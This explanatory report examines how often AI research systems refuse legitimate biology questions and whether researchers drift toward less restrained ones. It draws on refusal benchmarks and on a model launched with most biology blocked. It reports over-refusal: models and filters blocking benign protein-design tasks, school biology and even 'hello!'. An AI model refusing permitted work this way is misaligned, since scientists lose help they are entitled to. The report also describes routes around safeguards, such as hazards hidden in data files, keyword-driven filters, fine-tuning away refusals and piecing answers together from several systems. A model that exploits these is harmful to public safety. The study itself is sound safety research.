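# Market and User Selection Against AI Research Systems That Refuse Inquiries

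## What does it mean to select against AI systems that refuse research questions?

AI research systems are language models, or agents built on them, that scientists use to answer technical questions and carry out research tasks. An agent can complete many steps by itself, such as opening files, searching the literature and running software. Developers train and filter many of these systems to withhold help that could contribute to a biological or chemical weapon, and the same safeguards block some ordinary science. Systems vary greatly in how much help they withhold. The selection hypothesis is that if researchers drift towards the systems that withhold least, and developers and funders follow them, AI help as a whole could become less restrained even if no developer's safety training fails.

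In the typical case, a biologist asks an AI agent to run a half-hour analysis. Midway through, a safety filter stops the session. She gives the same instructions to another company's system, which finishes the analysis.

Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick described one such refusal in *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026). Their prompt concerned saponin, a soap-like compound that laboratories use to remove human material from a patient's sample so that the microbes in it are easier to sequence. Claude Opus 5.5, from the American company Anthropic, refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, so its developer no longer controls the safeguards. Quick, a molecular biologist who had written the prompt, scored the two best answers, both from open-weight models, at 85% and Opus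 5's at 75%. One prompt scored by one judge is not enough to rank the systems. The whole comparison cost only $4.59 in model fees. Constantinides and Quick advised colleagues whose field triggers the filter to find a backup model.

### Why some requests meet a refusal

Refusals matter more now that models run parts of the research themselves. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) describes protein-design software in which a language model directs 36 or more specialised tools, passing the output of one to the next. If the model refuses at any step, the run ends.

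Developers restrict biology more than most subjects because the worst case is so bad. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains that a virus can spread far from the site of an attack, and that cheap DNA synthesis and standard laboratory kits have removed some of the practical obstacles. In Anthropic's trials, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who could use Claude without safeguards scored much higher than those who had only the internet.

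Evidence from actual laboratories is thinner. Anthropic's pilot, with eight participants and fairly basic protocols, found no benefit from AI help. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised trial of novices using models from mid-2025. The trial found no significant overall benefit, but so many participants in both groups failed to complete the work that it had limited power to detect one. Models have improved since. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company's assessments indicate that Claude Fable 5, a more capable model than Opus 5, could give a malicious actor abilities they could not find elsewhere.

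Dangerous and useful biology overlap. Dual-use research is legitimate research whose methods or results could also cause harm. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against. Anthropic also cites captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A request for help with either kind of work may look much the same whoever sends it.

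Marshall and colleagues, who work at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, divide biological requests into tiers. They want systems to refuse general users' requests in the top tier, which covers narrow subjects such as obtaining live high-risk pathogens or evading the checks that DNA suppliers make on orders. General methods of virus engineering fall into a middle tier, which they would open to verified researchers. They think systems should always answer everything else, including harmless questions about alarming topics. Much of the disagreement between researchers and providers is about the middle tier, where a refusal can be both a sensible precaution and a real loss to science.

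### Where a refusal comes from

An AI system refuses a request when it withholds the substance of what the user asked for. The model itself may decline because it learned to in training, or the provider may use a separate classifier to filter requests and answers, which can block them regardless of what the model would have done. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) found that filters caused most of the refusals in the majority of the configurations they tested.

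Filters of this kind seem to respond largely to wording, and two test tasks from Wintermute and colleagues show this weakness. One is a request for small proteins that bind to cobra toxin, which resembles antivenom development but contains the word "toxin". The other is a request for routine advice on producing a protein from an attached file, and nothing in its wording is alarming, although the file encodes a toxin.

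The two layers also differ in who can change them and how fast. A provider can retrain a filter in weeks without changing the model. Once a model's parameters are public, anyone can run it without the original provider's filter, leaving only the trained refusals. Further training on a small amount of chosen data can undo even those, as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, points out in *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025).

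An agent can be blocked by material that the user never typed. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so an innocent instruction can trigger a block when the agent opens a virology paper. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a refused turn in its hosted agent service ends and the session goes idle. The builder's software receives the refusal as a successful response, so a pipeline that watches only for errors will miss it.

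Some providers use a fallback, which reroutes a flagged request to a less capable model. Flagged biology requests to Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 go to Opus 5. This happens automatically in Anthropic's own apps, but developers who use its API must switch it on. Constantinides and Quick, who reached the models through an outside service, got only a refusal from Opus 5.5, even though Opus 5 could answer their question.

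A false positive is a legitimate request that a safeguard treats as dangerous, and over-refusal is a system's tendency to refuse such requests. People count false positives differently, which makes some disputes hard to follow. Anthropic charges for biology refusals that occur before any output, and its *Refusals and fallback* justifies the charge by citing the low volume of false positives the company measures in that category. But Anthropic counts a false positive only when the filter flags something outside its intended scope, which includes dual-use work for Fable 5 and Opus 5.5. If the filter blocks a virologist's vaccine question, she would call that a false positive, while Anthropic would count it as a correct decision. Anthropic also deliberately blocks a margin of requests that it considers very likely benign.

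### How selection differs from training

Selection changes which AI systems people use, fund and copy, while training changes the systems themselves. Users can move to less restrained systems even if every system keeps the restraint its developer gave it, and better safety training in one system cannot hold back a user who has gone to another. Some writers use "selection" more broadly. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) counts gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training, as the most salient selection pressure on today's systems. The narrower sense is more useful for this problem because it separates what a developer controls from what its customers and rivals do.

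The idea predates the dispute over biology questions. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) argued that the traits that spread most through competition are likely to make the population of AI systems dangerous. It focused mainly on selfish behaviour. Willingness to answer biology questions is a more modest trait and much easier to observe.

Selection of this kind can occur without any system trying to attract customers. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), agents answered arithmetic problems in a market that rewarded either accuracy or brevity. The two rules produced populations that behaved differently, although no agent was strategising. Researchers use formal models of competition to study when such pressure prevails. One such model, in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), distinguishes installing alignment in a population of AI systems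 from sustaining it.

Four groups select against AI systems that refuse research questions, and individual users are the most vocal. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) reports that when Fable 5 returned to general use in July 2026 after a government-ordered shutdown, people posted screenshots of blocked questions about caterpillars and mitochondria, and some warned that they would cancel their subscriptions. Such warnings are weak evidence of actual cancellations. *When AI safety blocks vaccine research* gives a more telling account, in which a researcher working on a Lassa fever vaccine for Nigeria describes taking the project to three systems. ChatGPT and Claude restricted their help, while DeepSeek, a Chinese system, assisted with the design. The researcher asks what the safeguards on the other two systems had achieved.

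Builders, who choose a model for a research pipeline, make fewer choices with larger effects, since one choice can apply to thousands of later runs. Weidener and colleagues call this choice an "access-policy decision" and cite a protein-design test in which three of six leading models refused every task. Providers select when they copy what sells, and Weidener and colleagues note that providers now advertise lower rates of false refusal from one model generation to the next.

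Finally, investors and institutional buyers also select among AI systems. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) treats benchmark scores as a selection pressure because they guide deployment and funding. Institutions could also favor systems that refuse more. For example, a university worried about liability might prefer the stricter product.

### Three ways to measure restraint across systems

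Population-level restraint is the extent to which the available systems, as a group, withhold dangerous help. Measuring it starts with the share of requests classed as dangerous by experts that each system refuses. Systems range from restrained, refusing most of these requests, to permissive, refusing few. The share of legitimate requests that a system refuses needs a separate test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for both. On Marshall and colleagues' benchmark, the Beam model scored 64.6% on the dangerous prompts, second among 13 models, and responded as expected to 97.2% of the benign ones, slightly below all the other models.

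Let *r* be a system's refusal rate on dangerous requests and *s* its share of use. There are then three ways to sum up the population:

- The plain average adds up every *r* and divides by the number of systems, so that an obscure system counts as much as a popular one.
- The usage-weighted average adds up *s* × *r*, so that each system counts in proportion to its use.
- The floor is the lowest *r* among the systems that are capable enough to matter, meaning that they could give real help with a dangerous project.

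An invented market of five systems shows how these can part ways.

| System | Capable enough? | Refuses, January | Refuses, July | Share of use, January | Share of use, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 90% | 90% | 40% | 20% |
| B | Yes | 80% | 80% | 20% | 10% |
| C | Yes | 60% | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| D | Yes | 20% | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| E | No | 0% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| **Plain average** | | 50% | 56% | | |
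| **Usage-weighted average** | | 62% | 49% | | |
| **Floor** | | 20% | 30% | | |

No provider in this market loosened anything, and two of them tightened. The plain average and the floor both rose. The usage-weighted average fell by 13 points all the same, because system D's share of use had grown from 20% to 50%. With a prime for the July values, the change splits exactly into two parts:

change = Σ (*s*′ − *s*) × *r* + Σ *s*′ × (*r*′ − *r*)

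The first sum, the effect of users moving, is −20 points. The second, the effect of systems C and D becoming stricter, is +7 points. Now suppose that in December system E improves enough to cross the capability line. The floor drops from 30% to zero that day, but neither average changes.

Which measure matters depends on the person asking. The usage-weighted figure describes the average protection against somebody who puts a dangerous question to whatever assistant is already open. The floor describes the protection against a determined attacker who tries many systems. Actual protection can be weaker still, because of what Marshall and colleagues call "safeguard arbitrage", in which a person collects from several systems what no single one would supply. The floor is also the hardest to maintain over time. As it becomes cheaper to train a model of a given ability, more developers can do so,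 and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that safeguards on proprietary models may become obsolete if some of those developers add none.

Usage shares used as weights should come from biology and chemistry requests wherever anyone can count them. A researcher who keeps a backup model moves only the blocked tasks to it and may keep paying for the original, so a provider's overall market share could hardly change even if most of the sensitive biology work went elsewhere.

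### The argument in three links

The selection argument needs each of the following to hold:

1. Refusals cost legitimate users something, such as time, money or an unfinished project.
2. Users respond by moving their work, and do not merely complain or reword the question.
3. Market shares shift towards permissive systems, or providers loosen their safeguards to keep customers.

Any of these can fail without the others. A refusal may matter little if a fallback model answers well enough. Users may not switch because the alternative is weaker or their institution forbids it. A provider may also accept the loss. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked so that people in other fields could have the model sooner, even though it expected to frustrate biologists.

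Restraint falls only if giving legitimate users what they want also gives dangerous users more, a premise that the three links leave unstated. A provider that makes its filter more precise can refuse fewer legitimate requests from biologists and just as many dangerous ones. The evidence on this premise is mixed. Across the configurations that Wintermute and colleagues tested, refusal of legitimate tasks and refusal of concealed hazards rose together, with a correlation of 0.91. But Weidener and colleagues found that Grok 4.20, from Elon Musk's company xAI, refused 3% of their benign prompts and 82% of their dual-use ones, so the two rates can differ widely.

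## How often do AI systems refuse legitimate biology and chemistry?

Strict systems can drive researchers away only if they refuse legitimate work often enough to matter. Three benchmarks from 2026 measure this for biology. Most models refuse hardly any harmless requests. A smaller group, mainly Anthropic's more capable models, refuses about a tenth of harmless questions in the mildest cases and three quarters of ordinary research tasks in the worst. Chemistry has almost no comparable measurements.

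Tests for over-refusal go back a few years, but XSTest and OR-Bench did not concentrate on scientific work. XSTest used 250 hand-written safe prompts to show that models refuse harmless requests whose wording resembles something unsafe. OR-Bench expanded this approach to 80,000 prompts and found, across 32 models, that those with stricter safety training also tended to refuse more harmless requests.

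### What the benchmarks ask

RefusalBench, by Weidener and colleagues, consists of 141 requests for help with protein design, in 47 sets of three. The requests in a set are for the same kind of work on different proteins. One set, for example, is for designing a protein that binds tightly to a target. The target is EGFR, a human protein, in the benign version; a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium in the borderline version; and a *Staphylococcus* toxin that the US government regulates in the dual-use version. Since the task stays the same, a difference in refusals within a set should come from the target. The team ran every prompt five times on each of 19 models, and a panel of three other language models classified the answers.

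BioSecBench-Refusal, by Wintermute and colleagues, tests agents on longer tasks, most of which include data files. Fourteen experts wrote 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 "red-team" tasks, which are fictional projects with a hazard hidden in the data. The team tested 16 configurations, each pairing a model with the software that runs it as an agent.

BioTIER, by Marshall and colleagues, is the broadest of the three. Fifteen specialists wrote 542 questions in three risk tiers, with 249 in the top tier, 149 in the middle and 144 in the bottom, which covers harmless biology. Scoring assumes that a general user is asking, so a refusal is correct in the top and middle tiers. The team asked each of 52 models every question ten times.

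| | RefusalBench | BioSecBench-Refusal | BioTIER |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Authors** | Weidener and colleagues | Wintermute and colleagues | Marshall and colleagues |
| **Format** | Single request | Multi-step agent task, usually with files | Single question |
| **Legitimate items** | 47 | 61 | 144 |
| **Items where refusing counts as correct** | 47 dual-use prompts, plus a separate set of 15 clearly harmful ones | 46 | 398 |
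| **Systems tested** | 19 models | 10 models in 16 configurations | 52 models |
| **Legitimate items refused** | 0% to 91.5% | 7% to 74% | Almost 0% to 23.7% |

None of the three includes Opus 5, Fable 5 or anything newer. Results also go out of date quickly. Some of BioTIER's scores on dangerous questions moved by more than ten points within two months, although its scores on harmless ones barely changed.

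### How often harmless requests fail

Thirteen of the 19 models refused 6% or less of RefusalBench's benign prompts. The other six were Kimi K2.6 (91.5%), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, Claude Opus 4.7 (76.6%), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (57.9%) and three more Claude models (about 33% each).

The provider predicted refusal better than anything else Weidener and colleagues tested. On comparable prompts, the odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high for an Anthropic model as for other models. This estimate is imprecise because it rests on only 18 models, and the plausible range is about 6 to 78. Country of origin did not predict refusal. Kimi K2.6, which refused more than any other model, and DeepSeek's models, which refused almost nothing, are all Chinese. But the study included only one European model, and refusal rates varied widely among the American and Asian ones, so it could have missed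 a moderate difference between regions.

The same reason label, a general appeal to safety policy, applied to 99.8% of Anthropic's refusals. Weidener and colleagues take this as a sign that the refusals were stock messages rather than case-by-case reasoning by the model. They therefore attribute the effect to Anthropic's whole service, including its filters, rather than to the trained models alone.

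These averages combine very different refusal rates for different kinds of work. For harmless human proteins, the four Claude models refused 10% of requests to predict a structure and 84% of requests to design an enzyme. They also refused every request to make a human protein more stable, although the benchmark has only three such prompts. For borderline targets such as the tuberculosis protein, they refused 35% of requests to write analysis code and every request of any other type. An enzyme engineer would therefore find these models close to useless, even though a structural biologist might use one for weeks without trouble.

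The instructions that a builder gives a model can affect refusals as much as the choice of model. In a smaller experiment with 36 of the prompts, Amazon's Nova Pro refused under 1% of the time with the standard instruction and 87% of the time when told to decline anything doubtful. The overall refusal rates of the two Claude models in that experiment barely changed. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was told that the user was a credentialed researcher doing approved work, its refusals of benign prompts rose from 42% to 62%. Each figure comes from only 60 answers and their margins of error overlap, so the rise could be chance, but there is no sign that vouching for the user reduced refusals.

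Refusals were more common for agents doing realistic work than for the typical model in RefusalBench. Wintermute and colleagues found that even the most permissive configuration refused 7% of the routine tasks, and the strictest, which ran one of the Opus models, refused 74%. In most configurations, including GPT-5.5's, refusals came mainly from the provider's filter. For GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks and the model itself declined another 4%. A builder who rewrites the prompt to reassure the model would therefore address only the smaller source of refusals.

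The problem looks much milder in BioTIER, where most of the 52 models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the fewest, at 76.3%, followed by Opus 4.7 at 78.7%, and the other strict Claude models answered between 86% and 89%. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* calls over-refusal a "minority failure mode". That is fair as a count of models, but a researcher whose laboratory uses one of the strict models can still expect more refusals.

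Marshall and colleagues add that these errors are more common on questions close to dangerous subjects. Of the 144 harmless questions, 60 are of this kind, on topics such as how pathogens evolve or the history of bioweapons programmes, and 84 deal with ordinary biology. In their breakdown, Sonnet 4.6 consistently refused 23 of the 60 (38%) and 10 of the 84 (12%), while Opus 4.7 consistently refused 21 (35%) and 7 (8%). Somebody who asks dozens of ordinary biology questions a day would still notice a failure rate of roughly one in ten.

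### Why the results differ so much

GPT-5.5 refused 58% of the legitimate requests in RefusalBench, about 44% in BioSecBench-Refusal and at most about 2% in BioTIER. The RefusalBench and BioTIER figures both date from May 2026, so a change in the model or its filters is unlikely to explain the gap between them. The tests differ in their requests, their scoring and who decides which requests are legitimate.

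BioTIER's harmless questions tend to be short and conceptual, such as how to tell antibodies produced by a vaccine from those produced by an infection. RefusalBench asks for a design method, and BioSecBench-Refusal asks the agent to carry out the analysis, so both are closer to practical work. BioTIER's results suggest that the subject may matter too. Sonnet 4.6 refused three of the six harmless questions on protein engineering, which is RefusalBench's whole subject, and no other ordinary topic had a higher refusal rate.

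Agent tasks can also fail at more points. If, hypothetically, each step had an independent 2% chance of refusal, about 18% of ten-step jobs would stop before the end. Real steps are not independent, because a filter that passes the start of a project will often pass the rest. Even so, a refusal rate measured on single questions probably understates how often an agent's run is cut short.

The benchmarks also define legitimate requests differently. RefusalBench classifies prompts by fixed rules about the target, so a human protein with no biosecurity flag is benign, and a regulated toxin is dual-use whatever the purpose of the work. When a model refuses to design a protein that binds to the *Staphylococcus* toxin, RefusalBench therefore counts the refusal as a success. BioSecBench-Refusal classifies a very similar task involving cobra toxin as routine research, so refusing it counts against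 the model.

Wintermute and colleagues treat a task as legitimate if a published study could have included it. They acknowledge that this does not make the tasks perfectly safe, but describe refusing them as stricter than what scientific journals require. Marshall and colleagues use a different standard. Their middle tier includes a question about isolating viruses from bat droppings, which would be routine work for a wildlife virologist but which they want models to refuse for the general public.

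Each team's choices reflect its position. BioSecBench-Refusal comes from people who use these systems for biological engineering. One of them, Patrick Boyle, said in May 2026 that his daily experience with frontier AI was "one of frustration", according to LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*. BioTIER comes from a biosecurity organisation. Several AI companies helped fund it but had no say in the questions or the analysis. The share of legitimate work refused therefore depends partly on a judgment each team made before it tested any model, though this doesn't make the measurements wrong.

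Scoring is another source of disagreement, and RefusalBench defines its own headline refusal rate inconsistently. Its methods section counts outright refusals and answers with no usable content. Its results section counts outright refusals and indirect ones, in which the model deflects or answers a different question. According to a supplementary note, the main test counted all three kinds of response. The published rates for individual models match the definition in the results section.

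How refusals are counted makes no difference for the strictest models, since all four Claude models refused every dual-use prompt outright, but it matters for models in the middle. GPT-5.4 Mini's refusal rate on dual-use prompts is 42% by the published count and 31% by the definition in the methods. DeepSeek R1's refusal rate on benign prompts is 0.4% in the main results and 11.9% in the supplement. Answers with no usable content would explain that gap. The broad ranking is reliable, but small differences between models are weak evidence.

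Kimi K2.6 refused 95% of RefusalBench's dual-use prompts and almost as many of the benign ones. In BioTIER, a few weeks later, it answered nearly all the harmless questions. Judging from the shares that Marshall and colleagues report, it also appears to have answered about 324 of the 398 questions that models are supposed to refuse. Neither team explains the difference.

How each team handles empty answers may be part of the reason. When a model returns an empty answer, Marshall and colleagues score its reasoning instead, if they can recover it. RefusalBench counts an empty answer as a refusal in its separate set of 15 harmful prompts. But in the main RefusalBench test, the judges recorded nearly all of Kimi's answers to dual-use prompts as outright refusals, so empty answers are unlikely to be the full explanation. Another possibility is a filter between one team and the model. Until the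 cause is known, Opus 4.7's 77% is a safer upper figure for benign refusals in RefusalBench than Kimi's 92%.

### The thin evidence on chemistry

*onepot-Bench 0* (2026), a set of chemistry tests for language models, found that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 refused almost everything, including harmless chemistry, while DeepSeek V4 Flash refused almost nothing. It reports both as failures. The spread in biology is similar, but two models at opposite extremes do not show how a typical system responds to a working chemist.

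Weidener and colleagues cite an older test by David Noever and Forrest McKee, who asked four models about controlled substances. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73% of the questions, while a Mistral model tried to answer them all. Drug law is a different concern from chemical weapons, and all four models are now well out of date.

The biology benchmarks cover chemistry only where it involves toxins. BioTIER's toxin questions are all in the tiers that models should refuse, so they don't measure how often models refuse harmless requests. SecureBio plans to extend the benchmark to chemical risks. Nobody can yet reliably estimate how often AI systems refuse legitimate chemistry requests, and the rates in this section apply only to biology.

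### Does refusing more mean catching more?

A high refusal rate would be easier to defend if it showed that a system was catching dangerous requests. Weidener and colleagues test this with Youden's J, a measure that comes from the evaluation of medical tests:

J = refusal rate on dual-use prompts − refusal rate on benign prompts

J is the refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus the refusal rate on benign ones. A system that refused every dual-use prompt and no benign ones would score 1, while a system that refused both kinds equally often would score 0, whether it refused all of them or none. The overall refusal rate combines both kinds of refusal, so it can't be used to distinguish these cases.

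The last column of the table replaces the dual-use prompts with the 15 clearly harmful ones. These ask for practical help in making something more harmful and give no defensive or medical purpose.

| Model | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | Overall refused | J, dual-use | J, clearly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 90.9% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
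| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 75.0% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100% | 75.0% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3% | 42.1% | 20.7% | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 7.8% | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.00 | 0.14 |

Kimi K2.6 barely distinguished between a human protein and a regulated toxin, though it would rank as the safest model if judged by overall refusal rate alone. Grok 4.20 has the highest J of all 19 models but ranks seventh by overall refusal rate.

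The three Opus versions show how a provider can tighten its safeguards and refuse more legitimate requests with little visible benefit. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 behaved almost identically. Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had mostly answered, and 21 of them were benign. No prompt changed from refused to answered. J fell from 0.67 to 0.23, and Weidener and colleagues call the change a regression in calibration rather than a gain in safety.

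Their verdict needs some qualification. The earlier versions already refused every dual-use prompt, so RefusalBench could not have shown an improvement. It also did not test disguised requests, where a stricter filter might help. On BioTIER's dangerous questions, which left a little more room for improvement, Opus 4.6 refused 94.1% and Opus 4.7 refused 95.5%. On the harmless questions, Opus 4.7 did at least seven points worse than every other strict Claude model except Sonnet 4.6. Both benchmarks suggest that Anthropic gave up a good deal of usefulness for a small gain at most.

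J also has a weakness, because it depends on whether the dual-use prompts deserve a refusal. Some of them, like the request for a protein that binds to a toxin, could have medical uses. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rises from 0.13 to 0.92 when J is calculated on the clearly harmful prompts instead. The model refused 96% of those prompts and only 4% of the benign ones, which many biologists would consider close to ideal. It mostly answered the dual-use prompts with partial help and caveats, which a count of refusals doesn't capture. Weidener and colleagues have not yet assessed how useful these partial answers would be to someone with bad intentions.

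BioSecBench-Refusal is a harder test because the hazards in its red-team tasks are hidden. Refusal rates on those tasks ranged from 1% to 62%, and nearly every configuration refused routine tasks more often than red-team ones, so J would be negative for almost all of them. The gap widened as the biology required stricter laboratory containment, up to biosafety level 3. There were too few tasks at level 4, the highest, to tell whether the trend continued.

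Wintermute and colleagues infer from the 0.91 correlation between the two refusal rates that both respond to the wording of the request. This is plausible, but the correlation alone is modest evidence for it. The 16 configurations contain only ten models from four providers, and a provider that filters everything heavily will have high rates of both kinds of refusal, whatever triggers its filter. The design of the test also favours the result, because the experts wrote the red-team tasks to avoid alarming words, while many of the routine tasks are full of them. The benchmark therefore shows how filters perform when wording is a poor guide to danger. A careful attacker would create those conditions, but they are not typical of everyday use.

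Simpler filters seem to react to words. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* tested six freely available safety classifiers on 33 of the red-team tasks and 40 of the routine ones. Llama Guard 4 caught the most hazards, 76%, but blocked 22 of the 40 legitimate tasks. Five of the six classifiers blocked a project to control malaria by altering mosquito genes, and one of them labelled it sexual content. The most frequently blocked tasks all named a disease or another recognisable hazard. The large providers run their own, more elaborate systems, so these error rates do not apply to them.

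If wording misleads the agent, more reasoning about the biology might help. Wintermute and colleagues tried a variant in which the agent judged each task instead of performing it. They told the agent that the task might or might not raise a biosecurity concern, then had it accept or refuse and pick its reasons from a fixed list. A refusal counted as correct only if at least one reason matched a human reviewer's.

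Asking the models to judge the tasks rather than perform them had a small benefit. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of the red-team tasks when asked for a judgment, compared with 13% when doing the work. But in one configuration, GPT-5.5 itself also refused 20% of the routine tasks, in addition to the 40% that the filter blocked. Its own refusals had been about 4% when it was performing the tasks. On these figures, asking for a judgment increased refusals of legitimate work more than it improved detection, although the filters blocked so many runs that Wintermute and colleagues call the estimates preliminary.

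LatchBio saw something similar in the one classifier whose reasoning it could read. On tasks with hidden hazards, the reasoning was longer for correct verdicts than for wrong ones, while on legitimate tasks it was longer for wrong verdicts. In the malaria case, the reasoning identified the defensive purpose but still ended in a refusal.

### When almost every request is harmless

Even an excellent filter blocks mostly legitimate requests if dangerous ones are rare enough. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a provider receives 1,000,000 biology queries, 10 of them dangerous. Its filter catches 99% of the dangerous queries and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate ones.

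- Dangerous queries blocked: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9, or about 10.
- Legitimate queries blocked: 999,990 × 0.01 = 9,999.9, or about 10,000.

The filter would block about 1,000 legitimate queries for every dangerous one, so a blocked query would have roughly a 0.1% chance of being dangerous. Its J would still be 0.98, well above the best model's score on RefusalBench's dual-use prompts. J does not reflect the problem because it compares two rates and ignores how many queries of each kind arrive.

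Reducing false positives would greatly change the ratio of legitimate to dangerous queries blocked, while catching the last 1% of dangerous queries would hardly affect it. But the filter could wrongly flag only about one legitimate query in 100,000 if half of all blocked queries were to be dangerous. The ratio also depends heavily on how common dangerous queries are. With 1,000 of them in the million instead of 10, the same filter would block about ten legitimate queries for each dangerous one.

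Benchmarks cannot supply the missing number because their designers choose the mix of harmful and harmless questions. Models should refuse almost three quarters of BioTIER's questions, a far higher share than in a provider's ordinary traffic. The false-positive rates do not transfer directly to that traffic either, because much of the harmless material in these tests is close to dangerous subjects. A filter would presumably make mistakes less often on everyday questions about cell biology.

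Blocking 1,000 legitimate queries for every dangerous one does not show that the filter is a mistake. If one of the ten dangerous queries would have led to a pandemic, preventing it would far outweigh 10,000 interrupted analyses. But the filter does little good if the people behind those ten queries could reword them or get the same help from another system. Either way, nearly everyone it blocks is a legitimate customer, and the provider has to weigh a harm it may never observe against daily complaints.

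## What happened when a leading model was launched with most biology blocked?

Anthropic faced this trade-off in June 2026, when it launched Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model so far. It sent almost all biology queries to a weaker model, and scientists complained immediately. Two months later, Anthropic reduced this rerouting by about 85%, by its own count, but kept the restrictions on virology, toxicology and molecular design. It is uncertain whether the complaints caused the change, because Anthropic had already promised at launch to reduce false positives, and a government order took the model offline for 18 days in between.

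### Why Anthropic blocked so much

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and Anthropic gave it only to vetted partners. Anthropic added classifiers to Fable 5 for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier fired, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and Opus 5 later replaced it for biology. Anthropic said that most requests related to biology and chemistry would go to a fallback model, but that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

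Both statements can be true if few sessions involve biology. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 3 in every 100 sessions concern biology and the filter interrupts all 3, while the other safeguards interrupt 1 more. Overall, 4% of sessions are then interrupted, but for a biologist the rate is 100%.

Earlier Claude models blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic was no longer sure this was enough, because well-resourced attackers might want help with high-risk research and the new model was better at real scientific tasks. One of Anthropic's tests used adeno-associated viruses, which carry genes into patients' cells in gene therapy. Without special training, Mythos-class models were better than specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's shell. Someone could use the same skill to design a dangerous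 virus.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) sets two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known weapon capable of catastrophic harm. It reaches the higher one if it can replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as past the lower threshold and short of the higher one, but called the second judgment "much less clear" than for earlier models.

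The strongest evidence on the higher threshold came from a harmless exercise in which six biologists with doctorates, paired with experts in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way of protecting rice from an engineered fungus. Other testers found that the model made arithmetic errors in chemistry, presented invented figures as confidently as sourced ones and was poor at open-ended ideas. Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace most world-class specialists but could probably speed up an expert team working on a new weapon. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself, so this conclusion rests largely on its own judgment.

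The filter blocked even school biology because a more precise one would have taken longer to build. A precise filter has to recognise weapons research that an attacker disguises as ordinary science, and withstand deliberate attempts to bypass it. Anthropic said that waiting for such a filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

The wish to launch soon led to more refusals, at least for two months, whereas the selection hypothesis usually treats competition as pressure to refuse less. The timing also had a commercial side, since the launch came just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed for a stock-market listing (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Fortune).

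### The complaints

The next day, The Register published a collection of complaints in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026). Mike Famulare, a principal research scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that Fable 5 switched him to Opus 4.8 at the start of almost every session, including one in which he had typed only "hello!". He said that no files or code were in view when the filter fired, so the wording of his request cannot explain his case. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory for Genomic Medicine, wrote that the filter flagged the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk.

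Some people friendly to Anthropic agreed that the filter was too broad. Goldman reported that Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined the company the month before, welcomed the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

The filter's behaviour also changed over time. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" the day after the launch triggered a downgrade, but the same question got a normal answer by the time the article came out. Either Anthropic had adjusted the filter by then or its results varied from one attempt to the next.

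The only systematic count from outside the company is small and unreviewed. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* took 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard set of exam questions, with 15 from each of eight subjects. Opus 4.8 answered them all. Fable 5's filter blocked 43:

| Subject | Blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
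| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| Mathematics, philosophy, econometrics | 0 in each |

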